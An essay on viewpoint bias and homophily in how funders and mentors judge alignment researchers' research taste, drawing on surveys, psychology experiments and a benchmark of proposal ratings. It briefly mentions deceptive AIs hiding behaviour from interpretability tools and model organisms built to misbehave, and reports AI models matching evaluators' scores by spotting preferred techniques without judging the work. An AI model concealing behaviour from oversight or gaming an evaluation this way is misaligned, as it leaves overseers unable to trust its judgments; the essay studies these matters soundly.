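# Homophily and viewpoint bias in judging the research taste of AI alignment researchers

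## What research taste is and who judges it in AI alignment

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to keep future, more capable systems under human control. Researchers use the term in several senses. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish systems that reliably do the tasks people set them, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not take control away from humanity. The term came into use around 2016 among people worried about an AI takeover, and that worry still motivates many alignment grants and training programmes.

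Research taste is the ability to choose, before results are in, problems and approaches that turn out to matter. The *Research Taste* page on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish, defines it as the "intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". The difference matters here because anyone can feel sure of an intuition, but only later events show whether it reflected an ability.

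Evaluators cannot wait for those events. Funders, mentors and employers commit money, places and salaries before a project has run, and many applicants are too young to have a record. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that some safety proposals are far more important or tractable than others, so choosing a poor direction can waste a great deal of time. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expects this choice to matter more as AI makes coding and running experiments easier. He argues that the judgment to decide which questions deserve the effort will then be scarce.

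The people who judge taste usually have strong views about alignment. Each has a worldview, a set of linked beliefs about how hard alignment is, how AI will develop and what kind of research helps. Each applicant has an agenda, a line of research together with the assumptions that make it worth doing. Homophily is the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself, here in views, methods or background. Viewpoint bias is narrower. It means rating work of the same quality higher because its author shares the evaluator's views on contested questions. There is some evidence of homophily in citations near alignment. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and researchers in AI safety each mostly cite their own side. A typical evaluator may therefore have read little of the other side's work, although citation patterns do not show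 that anyone's work was misjudged.

### Grants, fellowships and jobs

A grantmaker mostly sees a proposal of a few pages, a budget, a CV, and perhaps a reference from someone the grantmaker knows. The proposal is fairly direct evidence of taste because it names a problem and a way to attack it. But it also reflects the applicant's research agenda, and the grantmaker can't separate the two from the text alone.

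Mentored fellowships, such as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS) and the Anthropic Fellows Program, place newcomers with an experienced researcher for some months. Mentors typically select fellows using an application form, written answers and perhaps a test task or a short interview. Once the fellowship starts, the mentor sees much more, including which experiments the fellow drops, which odd results they pursue and how quickly they abandon bad ideas. This is probably the best view of taste that anyone in the field gets, but it comes after admission, and mentors commonly admit people to work on the mentor's own agenda.

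Laboratories such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, judge applicants by their papers, interviews, coding tests and sometimes a paid trial. Papers appear to give these employers the results that grantmakers lack, but a junior applicant's papers mainly show how well they carried out a project, because a supervisor often picked the problem.

### What alignment researchers disagree about

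The oldest dispute is over how hard alignment is. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes two researchers who have become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that language models absorb an understanding of human values from their training text, and that progress has been smooth enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

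Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reads today's models similarly, calling them pretty well aligned, but draws the opposite lesson. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. So far, he says, a person can read what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, but that check fails with systems smarter than their overseers, and nobody has yet had to work without it. He is most worried about long training on tasks such as running a business, which rewards a system for gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave such training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun it. The two camps therefore agree about most of the evidence but differ on whether evidence from current systems applies to future ones.

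That same question divides people who run experiments from people who do theory. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave up the ambitious goal of fully reverse-engineering them for proxy tasks that it can test on today's models. The appeal is that researchers can find out from a test that they are wrong. Theorists reply that the researchers may be testing the wrong thing. One respondent to a July 2026 poll by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that studies how to build compassion into AI, said that the field neglects agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, and that hardly anyone is working on it. The respondent considered the usual training methods very dangerous and interpretability probably insufficient. Hubinger also expects alignment to be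 hard, but he wants more "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in a known way so that they can practise detecting and fixing it.

The best evidence for handing alignment research to AI systems comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Anthropic reports that the best method improved safety scores while preserving capability, held up on a model 4.5 times larger, and beat ideas from experienced researchers. The comparison group was 28 people with at least a year in technical safety and a paper on the relevant failure. But every task had a benchmark or an automated audit to score it, and according to the paper, the result may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

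Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect trouble with open-ended research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that, even if the AI is not plotting anything, training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, copies of one model share blind spots, and a pile of studies with a common flaw looks like overwhelming evidence. Hubinger, whose view is somewhere in between, thinks automation is a very good plan but doubts that it excuses people from working on the hard parts now, partly because they would otherwise have no way to judge the machine's output. Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. In the 25 interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which concerned AI research in general, people at the leading companies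 regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, while academics were systematically sceptical.

Because of these disputes, evaluators can disagree about whether work is helpful or harmful, as well as about how much it matters. Jha and colleagues give the example of work that stops a model from inventing facts. Someone worried about misinformation will count it as progress, while someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Two evaluators could read such a proposal with equal care and agree on every technical point, yet give it opposite marks.

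### What the surveys show

No survey covers the whole field well, and each has a sampling problem. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and believes that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. On a five-point scale, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

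This is decent evidence that beliefs cluster into worldviews. The links are loose, however, because Field connected two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, so many people could hold a mix of beliefs from different clusters. Safety researchers also made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came through one fellowship in Cambridge. The survey is better evidence of the gap between alignment and the rest of AI than of splits within alignment.

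For those, an older poll is more useful. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom answered a post on the online forum LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability, less so about getting AI to solve alignment, and least about theory. Even so, most doubted that current research was on track to solve the problem or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. They work at AE Studio, a company with a declared interest in neglected approaches, so this explanation partly supports their own work, though I think a theorist and an experimentalist could both accept it.

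Respondents also predicted the field's ranking of research directions very accurately, so an applicant can make a good guess at which agenda a typical evaluator will like.

The newest data come from CaML's 2026 polls, which drew 1,444 votes across 15 questions. Of the community voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 invited researchers was much more evenly split, with a mean of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Some panellists thought the tools would keep working given reasonable precautions in training, while one expected an arms race. If the 84% are right, a good deal of interpretability research rests on a false hope. The poll doesn't show whether they are right, and neither sample represents alignment researchers. Anyone on the Effective Altruism Forum could vote, and one reader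 counted about half the panel as working mainly on animal welfare, digital sentience or extreme suffering, which CaML largely conceded.

### Why results seldom settle the matter

In most sciences, poor judgment about which problems to work on becomes apparent in time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light needed. Physicists believed in it on poor evidence until iteration corrected their judgment, through Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

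Developers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers have less to iterate on. They want to know whether a very advanced system would do something disastrous once it was free to, but they can't safely release one to find out, and the superhuman systems that worry them most don't exist yet. They instead study proxies such as honesty tests, model organisms and weaker models. Someone must then judge what the proxy implies for the real case, and Bowkis and colleagues class that judgment among the tasks where human opinion is systematically unreliable. They also include decisions about which research directions to pursue, which are decisions of research taste.

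A successful project may therefore not change its critics' minds. If an experiment on a current model works, a sceptic can say that a more capable model would have behaved differently, and if someone proves a theorem, another sceptic can say that no real system will satisfy its premises. Either sceptic may be right, and neither result does much to correct an evaluator who misjudged the researcher.

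Attempts to measure taste face the same problem. Baig and colleagues tested how well AI models pick the better of two safety proposals. They had no record of which proposals had succeeded, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key, even though those researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. This was a sensible choice, and perhaps the only one available, but it means the test cannot detect mistakes that the experts share.

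### Two applicants and three kinds of error

Suppose two people apply for the same fellowship. Applicant A wants to train a small language model to hide a bad behavior, then measure which interpretability tools can find it. Applicant B wants to prove under what conditions a system far more capable than its overseers would still accept correction, but has no such system to test the proof on. Suppose also that they are equally skilled. Their past work is equally careful, both can say what would count as failure, and someone who already knew how AI will develop would give the two projects the same chance of mattering.

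An evaluator could still prefer A for several distinct bad reasons. One is personal favouritism, for example because the evaluator once supervised A or owes A's referee a favour. Declaring conflicts of interest or using an evaluator with no ties to the applicants or their referees removes most of it. Another is random error, which doesn't consistently favour either applicant. An evaluator who was tired or misread a paragraph of B's proposal might have misread A's on another day. A third is viewpoint bias, which is a response to the content of the proposals. An evaluator who has never met either applicant and reads both proposals attentively can still rate A higher because A's assumptions sound sensible to them.

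Averaging evaluators' scores reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Suppose applicants A and B both deserve 6.5 out of 10, and every evaluator adds 1.5 points for a shared worldview and subtracts 1.5 for an opposed one. If four of five evaluators share A's worldview and the fifth shares B's, A averages (4 × 8 + 5) / 5 = 7.4 and B averages (4 × 5 + 8) / 5 = 5.6. A panel of a hundred in the same proportions would have less noise in its averages but the same expected gap of 1.8 points, so it would favor A with more confidence.

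Real cases are harder to sort. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of researchers discussing their disagreements and found that some had misread a proposal, which is noise, while others differed over how well a technique would work. The second kind of disagreement could involve viewpoint bias, but it need not. A grantmaker who believes that theory cannot help in time has a reason to turn down B's project, but is biased if they go on to conclude that B is a weaker researcher than A.

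## Why agreement is taken for good judgment

An evaluator who thinks B is wrong about theory can sometimes reasonably infer that B is a weaker researcher. Good researchers presumably answer more hard questions correctly than weak ones do, so if the evaluator is probably right about a question, a candidate who agrees is somewhat more likely to be good. A teacher marking an exam reasons the same way, except that the evaluator has to use their own opinions as the answer key.

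### What one agreement is worth

Take a contested question with two possible answers, such as whether safety results from today's models will hold for far more capable ones. Suppose that a good candidate answers it correctly with probability g, a weak candidate does so with probability w, and the evaluator's own view is right with probability q. The evaluator and the candidate agree when both are right or both are wrong. With a good candidate this happens with probability gq + (1 − g)(1 − q), and with a weak one it happens with probability wq + (1 − w)(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of agreement, which is the factor by which an agreement should multiply the odds that the candidate is good:

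[gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)] / [wq + (1 − w)(1 − q)]

Let g be 0.8 and w be 0.5, so that weak candidates are in effect guessing, and suppose that 30% of candidates are good, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. For an evaluator who is right nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48. The odds rise to 0.63, a probability of 0.39. A disagreement has a ratio of 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52 and lowers the probability to 0.18. Less reliable evaluators should move less:

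| Chance that the evaluator is right (q) | Candidate is good, after agreement | Candidate is good, after disagreement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

After one agreement, even an evaluator who is never wrong should raise the probability that a candidate is strong only from 0.30 to 0.41, because weak candidates guess correctly half the time. An evaluator who is right half the time should not change that probability at all.

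These figures assume that candidates reach their answers independently of the evaluator's view. But applicants often know what a funder or mentor thinks, and respondents to Berg and colleagues' poll predicted the field's preferences very accurately. If weak candidates repeat the evaluator's view 70% of the time and good candidates agree 74% of the time, agreement raises the probability that a candidate is good only from 0.30 to 0.31, even at q = 0.9.

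### Overconfidence and double counting

Evaluators don't know q, the chance that their own view is right, so they rely on how sure they feel. An evaluator who feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time will rate a candidate who agrees 21 points above one who disagrees, when the evidence supports a gap of 5.

This kind of overconfidence is almost certain to be common on contested questions. If a field splits evenly over a question with two answers, half of its members are wrong, so the average q is 0.5. Any one evaluator may be better than average, but two evaluators can't both be right in nine out of ten of the disputes where they take opposite sides. A lopsided majority raises the average only if the majority is right. In CaML's poll, 84% of community voters took the same side on whether deceptive AIs will fool interpretability tools, so either 84% or 16% of the voters will turn out to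 be right.

Psychologists have an explanation for why the evaluator doesn't notice this bias. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reviews work by Keltner and Robinson on "naïve realism". People tend to assume that they see the world objectively, so they attribute an opponent's different view to ideology or some other personal distortion. An evaluator who does this will treat a disagreement as evidence about the other person's judgment but not about their own.

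Counting related agreements as separate evidence makes matters worse. Suppose an applicant thinks that alignment is hard, that tests on current models say little about future ones, and that the field needs more theory, and the evaluator agrees on all three. If the evaluator treats the agreements as independent at q = 0.9, each multiplies the odds that the applicant is good by 1.48. Together they multiply the odds by 3.24 and raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.58. But if the second and third views simply follow from the first, the three agreements amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability should be 0.39. MacCoun lists failing to adjust for evidence that isn't independent among the common errors of people who are honestly trying to be accurate.

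In practice the three views will be partly linked. Field's survey found clusters of belief with fairly loose ties, so three agreements are probably stronger evidence than one but weaker than three independent ones. The same worldview can also appear in the proposal, the interview, and a reference from a like-minded colleague, so it is easy to count it more than once.

The two mistakes compound. An evaluator who is 90% sure of a worldview and counts it three times gives an applicant who shares it a 0.58 probability of having good judgment, and an applicant who rejects it 0.06. If the evaluator is actually right 60% of the time, counting the worldview once gives 0.32 and 0.27.

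### Agreement and the quality of work

The arithmetic shows how large the error could be, but not that people make it. *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports the best-known experiment on whether they do. Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for schoolwork. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether preschoolers lose interest in puzzles once rewards for solving them stop. Some psychologists had argued that they do, and behaviourists strongly denied it.

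Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods. One group then saw results that favoured rewards, and another saw the same curves with the labels swapped, so that rewards did harm. Three other groups saw mixed results or none, and 67 reviewers replied in all. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers who saw the welcome results gave the methods 4.2, and those who saw the unwelcome results gave them 2.4. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between "accept after moderate revision" and "revise heavily or reject". Both groups found the topic about equally relevant (5.2 and 4.9), so they differed in their opinion of the work.

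The most telling result came from a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked in the manuscript, which claimed that the experimenters had divided eight children evenly into threes. Of the reviewers who saw unwelcome results, 71.4% pointed this out, compared with 25% of those who saw welcome results and 35.7% of those who saw no results. This suggests that unwelcome results increased reviewers' scrutiny more than welcome results reduced it, although the reviewers who saw no results also had one fewer clue to the mistake.

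Mahoney also asked the reviewers how closely they expected to agree with one another. They predicted reliabilities of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual values ranged from −0.07 for the relevance of the topic to 0.30 for the final recommendation. A reviewer who expects that much agreement will naturally find a dissenter's judgment odd.

Each group had only 12 to 14 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, rather than asking them. Reviewers tend to like studies that find something, but this can't account for the gap between Mahoney's welcome and unwelcome versions, because both reported a clear effect, in opposite directions. Evidence of that tendency comes from a trial by Emerson and colleagues, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). In it, 210 reviewers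 for two orthopaedic journals gave lower marks for methods, and found more errors, when a manuscript reported no difference between treatments than when an otherwise identical one reported a positive finding.

In the first of two studies in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave advanced graduate students in the sciences either weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues, then had them rate research reports of high or low quality. Students gave better ratings to reports that agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. Because Koehler created the beliefs himself, existing differences between believers and doubters can't explain this effect.

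Koehler's second study used scientists who already disagreed about extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), he mailed questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. Each received a report of an invented telepathy experiment. The reports varied in their results and in the quality of their methods, such as how the experimenters randomised the trials and kept the "sender" apart from the "receiver". Both groups gave better ratings to reports that supported their side. MacCoun notes that the effect was stronger among the sceptics, though by Ersby's account that difference was only marginally significant. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* applied a similar design to violent video games much later, but Koehler's study is closer to a dispute within research.

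The later video game study had about 660 participants. Those who believed that violent games cause aggression gave a rating of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that found none. Sceptics rated the study without an effect higher, at 4.15 against 3.36. In *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, people chose between pairs of experiments, and their preference for a positive result grew by 0.29 for each step on a five-step scale of belief in the hypothesis. A large sample, which is a real methodological strength, added 0.34, about as much as a step or two of belief.

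Scientific training doesn't seem to reduce this bias much. In a 2023 conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani reported that beliefs swayed the scientists' ratings more than the undergraduates', even though only graduate students and faculty could spot weak experimental results. A poster abstract without effect sizes is weak evidence, but it fits Koehler's and Mahoney's findings about professionals.

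The size of this bias is uncertain. The lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* warns that psychologists have exaggerated the evidence for harmful biases, that their experiments are often artificial, and that the grounds for calling someone's reasoning mistaken are often poor. MacCoun found that this bias is robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to replicate among moderates. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* covers a field experiment on a related bias, the preference for significant results. The experiment found a modest effect among real reviewers, whereas earlier studies had mostly found larger ones. Alignment reviewers with mild views may therefore show little bias, but many of the people who fund and mentor alignment work have strong views, which are often why they took up the work.

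### Agreement and the competence of people

Those experiments are about papers. Two others come closer to research taste, because participants judged how good someone else was at a task.

Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, had 25 people in a brain scanner bet on whether an adviser would correctly predict the rise or fall of a simulated share price. After each bet they saw the adviser's prediction, and then whether it was right. Each adviser had a fixed chance of being correct, so the best method was to ignore one's own opinion and count how often the adviser was right. In the model that best fitted their bets, people raised or lowered their opinion of an adviser twice, first when they saw the prediction, depending on whether they agreed with it, and again when they learned the outcome. Participants also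 gave human advisers more credit for a correct prediction if they had agreed with it beforehand, but they did not do this for computer programs.

In that experiment, participants saw the outcome within seconds, and it corrected some of their first impression. In alignment, the outcome may take years to appear or never appear, which leaves an evaluator with an impression based on agreement alone. The experiment had only 25 participants, so its details are shaky.

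In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested whether agreeing with someone on one subject affects how people judge that person's skill at something unrelated. American participants recruited online sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and also said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer they saw the answer of one of four advisers, who they thought were other participants but were computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, which is no better than guessing. After each shape, participants saw whether the adviser had been right.

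They then rated each adviser's competence at shapes from 0 to 100. In a final stage they chose, over 120 new shapes, which of two advisers to hear from, knowing that better performance could earn them a bonus. Marks and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice:

| Adviser | Competence rating (first / second experiment) | Share of choices (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right on 80% of shapes | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% |
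| Like-minded, right on 50% | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% |
| Opposed, right on 80% | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% |
| Opposed, right on 50% | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% |

In both experiments, participants rated a like-minded adviser who was guessing as more competent than a political opponent who was usually right. Political agreement raised these ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. In the first experiment, participants also chose the like-minded guesser more often, but in the second that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Once they had heard an answer, they were about as willing to change their minds for the accurate opponent as for the like-minded guesser, or slightly more so. Most of the harm therefore came when they decided whom to consult.

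Some features of the design probably inflated the effect. Only participants who could reliably say which advisers resembled them reached the final stage, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. Each participant also saw only 20 shape answers from each adviser, so the difference between 80% and 50% accuracy was about six correct answers, which is easy to lose track of among four advisers. A grantmaker with time to read a CV carefully might do better. On the other hand, politics had no bearing on the shapes, and participants had no reason to trust their own opinions about them. An evaluator who agrees with an applicant about interpretability has a much more plausible reason to think the applicant is good at it, so the mistake will be harder to recognise.

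### When it is rational to discount a view

A sceptic about telepathy could reply to Koehler that there was no bias. If telepathy almost certainly doesn't exist, a report that claims to demonstrate it is probably flawed, and a careful reader should rate it lower.

The reply is correct up to a point. Suppose the sceptic gives telepathy a 1% chance of being real and thinks one study in five has a hidden flaw. Flawed studies come out positive half the time. Sound ones come out positive 90% of the time if telepathy is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. The sceptic should then put the chance of a hidden flaw at 68% after a positive report and 12% after a negative one. Someone who gives telepathy a 90% chance but otherwise makes the same assumptions should put it at only 13% after a positive report, and both readers would be reasoning correctly.

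*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people who see the same data can both become more confident in opposite views without either reasoning badly, depending on how each thinks the data come about. For example, if a model gets a perfect score on an honesty test, someone who thinks current models can't fake such a test will be reassured, while someone who thinks they can may become more worried.

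But this defence covers only flaws that the reader can't see. It doesn't extend to a methods section they can read, which is equally good or bad whichever way the results came out. MacCoun explains this with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with a measure of how strongly the evidence bears on the question. A person's prior may properly affect their conclusion, but it shouldn't also change how strong they judge the evidence to be, because then the prior counts twice.

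Mahoney's typing error is a harder case. It makes sense to check surprising results more carefully when time is short, but not to then compare the two camps by the errors found, as if both had been checked equally. At Mahoney's rates, a reviewer who reads equally flawed papers from both camps would find nearly three times as many errors in the work of the camp they disagree with. After a few years they might sincerely believe that the other side is sloppy, and have examples to support that belief.

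The prior also has to be well supported. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* likewise allows that it is often sensible for ordinary readers to judge a new claim by their existing beliefs, if those beliefs rest on a rich body of reliable sources. A physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine easily meets that condition. An alignment researcher who is sure that theory won't help in time has mostly arguments to support that belief, and other informed people have heard and rejected them.

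Evaluators can also defend a decision by pointing to the harm a mistake would do. In the standard account, as MacCoun gives it, a person should accept a claim only if its probability exceeds the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. A grantmaker who thinks a bad grant does three times as much damage as a missed good one should therefore fund only projects with more than a 75% chance of being good. This can justify a higher bar for work that might speed up dangerous AI, but a refusal on those grounds is no reason to lower the estimate of the applicant's ability.

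To draw that further conclusion, the evaluator needs g to be well above w, meaning that good researchers get the disputed question right much more often than weak ones. For many technical questions they do. If a proposal uses a metric that plainly can't detect what the applicant wants to measure, a good researcher would usually have noticed, so an evaluator is right to hold it against the applicant. This is much less clear for the big disputes about alignment, because skill improves with feedback and researchers have had very little of it on these questions. Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso have both worked on alignment professionally, and they interpret much of the same evidence in opposite ways. If good researchers are right about such questions 60% of the time instead of 80%, then even an evaluator with q = 0.9 should move only from 0.30 to 0.33 after an agreement and to 0.26 after a disagreement.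 If the evaluator is also right only 60% of the time, the figures are 0.31 and 0.29. Evaluators therefore have good reason to score how well people work separately from what they believe.

Agreement should also count for less as direct evidence comes in. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months knows far more about the fellow's taste than they could learn from the fellow's opinion on how hard alignment is. But participants in Marks and colleagues' experiments kept giving weight to politics even though they had direct evidence.

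## How often experienced alignment researchers agree about a proposal

The experiments on agreement and competence used psychologists, students and online volunteers. TASTE comes closest to testing alignment researchers, because Baig and colleagues had to measure how much their human raters agreed before they could score AI models against them.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 project proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred questions that might have led to them, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders and a final selection for variety narrowed these to three per question, 135 in all, each about 250 words long.

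Ten researchers from MATS and from Constellation, an independent research centre, rated the proposals. All did empirical safety work and had between six months and four years of experience. Baig and colleagues asked them to think like mentors choosing projects for two fellows to work on for four months. The raters gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical AI-written idea) to 5 (what an experienced full-time researcher might propose), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each set of three proposals.

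Four raters scored each set of 15 proposals. They first worked alone for 90 minutes, then split into two pairs, discussed the proposals for an hour and revised their scores, so each rater spent about ten minutes per proposal. Because partners can influence each other's scores, Baig and colleagues compared each rater only with the two people in the other pair. They counted how often two raters preferred the same one of two proposals, which would happen half the time if everyone guessed.

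### Agreement before and after discussion

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion (comparisons) | Agreement after discussion (comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing, and the difference could be due to chance. Discussion did not raise the overall agreement rate. Agreement reached 68% only in the fifth of comparisons where a rater still felt strongly confident after discussion.

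Discussion may have helped by showing raters which of their opinions to trust. Averaging the partners' earlier scores gave only 57% agreement, so the conversation itself seems to have added something. But the 68% agreement after discussion comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and strongly confident raters had already agreed 59% of the time before they talked. Confidence also predicted agreement better for some raters than for others. One rater supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons and agreed with the other pair on 62% of them, while six others supplied the remaining 28 and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and three of the ten raters supplied none.

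When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83%, but only 18 comparisons had a gap that large. To get more data, they compared proposals written for different questions. Often no outside rater had scored both proposals, so they randomly chose one outside rater's score for each, much as if a funder had sent each application to a different reviewer. With strong confidence and a two-point gap, agreement on these comparisons was 79%.

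The final benchmark uses both filters and caps how often a proposal can appear, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 eligible pairs. That leaves 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where an outside rater had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Without the four most common proposals, it was about 70%. Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. It could also be too high, since they tested their filters on the same judgments they used to estimate agreement.

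In either case, the 77% figure applies to the choices that researchers found clearest. A grantmaker also has to decide the unclear ones, so the 53% figure is more relevant to someone evaluating an ordinary set of proposals alone.

### What the raters disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions. AI models then summarised the disagreements, listed their causes and assigned each of the 129 disagreements one main cause, so the share for each cause is rough.

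| Main cause | Share | Worldview or noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how well a technique will work or how future AIs will behave | 23% | Mostly worldview |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Partly worldview |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Noise |
| One rater did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Gap in knowledge |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Noise |
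| Doubt about how far the proposal had to answer its question | 5% | Noise |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Different expectations come closest to worldview as defined earlier. Someone who thinks future models will hide their aims will value a project that prepares for this, while a colleague who doubts it will consider the project wasted effort, even though both have read the proposal properly. Differences in how raters weight criteria are harder to classify. A rater may prefer tractable projects because they believe little time remains, or because they have watched ambitious projects fail. In one recorded discussion, a rater defended a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner thought it unoriginal. They understood each other but kept their rankings.

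Misreadings, confusing text and doubts about the instructions make up 28% of the disagreements, and more time or better writing should remove most of them. When raters disagree because one of them doesn't know the earlier work, the one who does is the better judge. That leaves up to 44% of disagreements that could reflect worldview. This figure probably understates the problem for the field as a whole, because all ten raters did empirical work and none were theorists. The source proposals also came from only three areas of empirical work: controlling models that may be hostile, building model organisms, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

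The study also can't show how much of the 44% was viewpoint bias, because an AI model wrote the proposals and the raters had no applicant to judge unfavorably.

### Taste as whatever the raters agree on

When researchers' preferences are the answer key, good judgment in effect means predicting what a confident researcher prefers. How well this measures real research taste depends on why researchers agree.

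Suppose one of two proposals is better, and two equally skilled raters each pick it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 53% corresponds to p = 0.62, 68% to p = 0.80, and 77% to p = 0.87. The initial agreement of 53% therefore doesn't show that the raters lacked taste, because raters who are right 62% of the time agree only slightly more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

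But the calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes, as two people who always prefer experiments to theory might. The 53% agreement probably rules out a strong shared bias in these raters' judgments of these proposals. However, the proposals were so similar that a shared worldview would have given raters little reason to prefer one over another. If the set had included theoretical work, the same ten people might well have agreed more, but the higher figure would have been less reassuring because it could have reflected a shared bias.

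The answer key also comes mostly from three of the ten raters, whose preferences supply 79 of the 92 answers. One of them supplies 38, and four raters supply none. On 16 pairs, most of the outside judgments disagreed with the key.

### How AI models scored

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the key most often, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very strong on general tests, scored 51% and 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%.

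These scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about five points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would typically reach about 60% too. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it got more room to reason, and it scored 69% on pairs written for different questions. It scored only 31% on pairs written for the same question, apparently because it favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to.

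Some models also received examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments. With these examples, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written reasons often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a way to predict an evaluator's scores without judging the work, which should worry any funder considering such models for screening applications.

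### Grant reviewers in other fields

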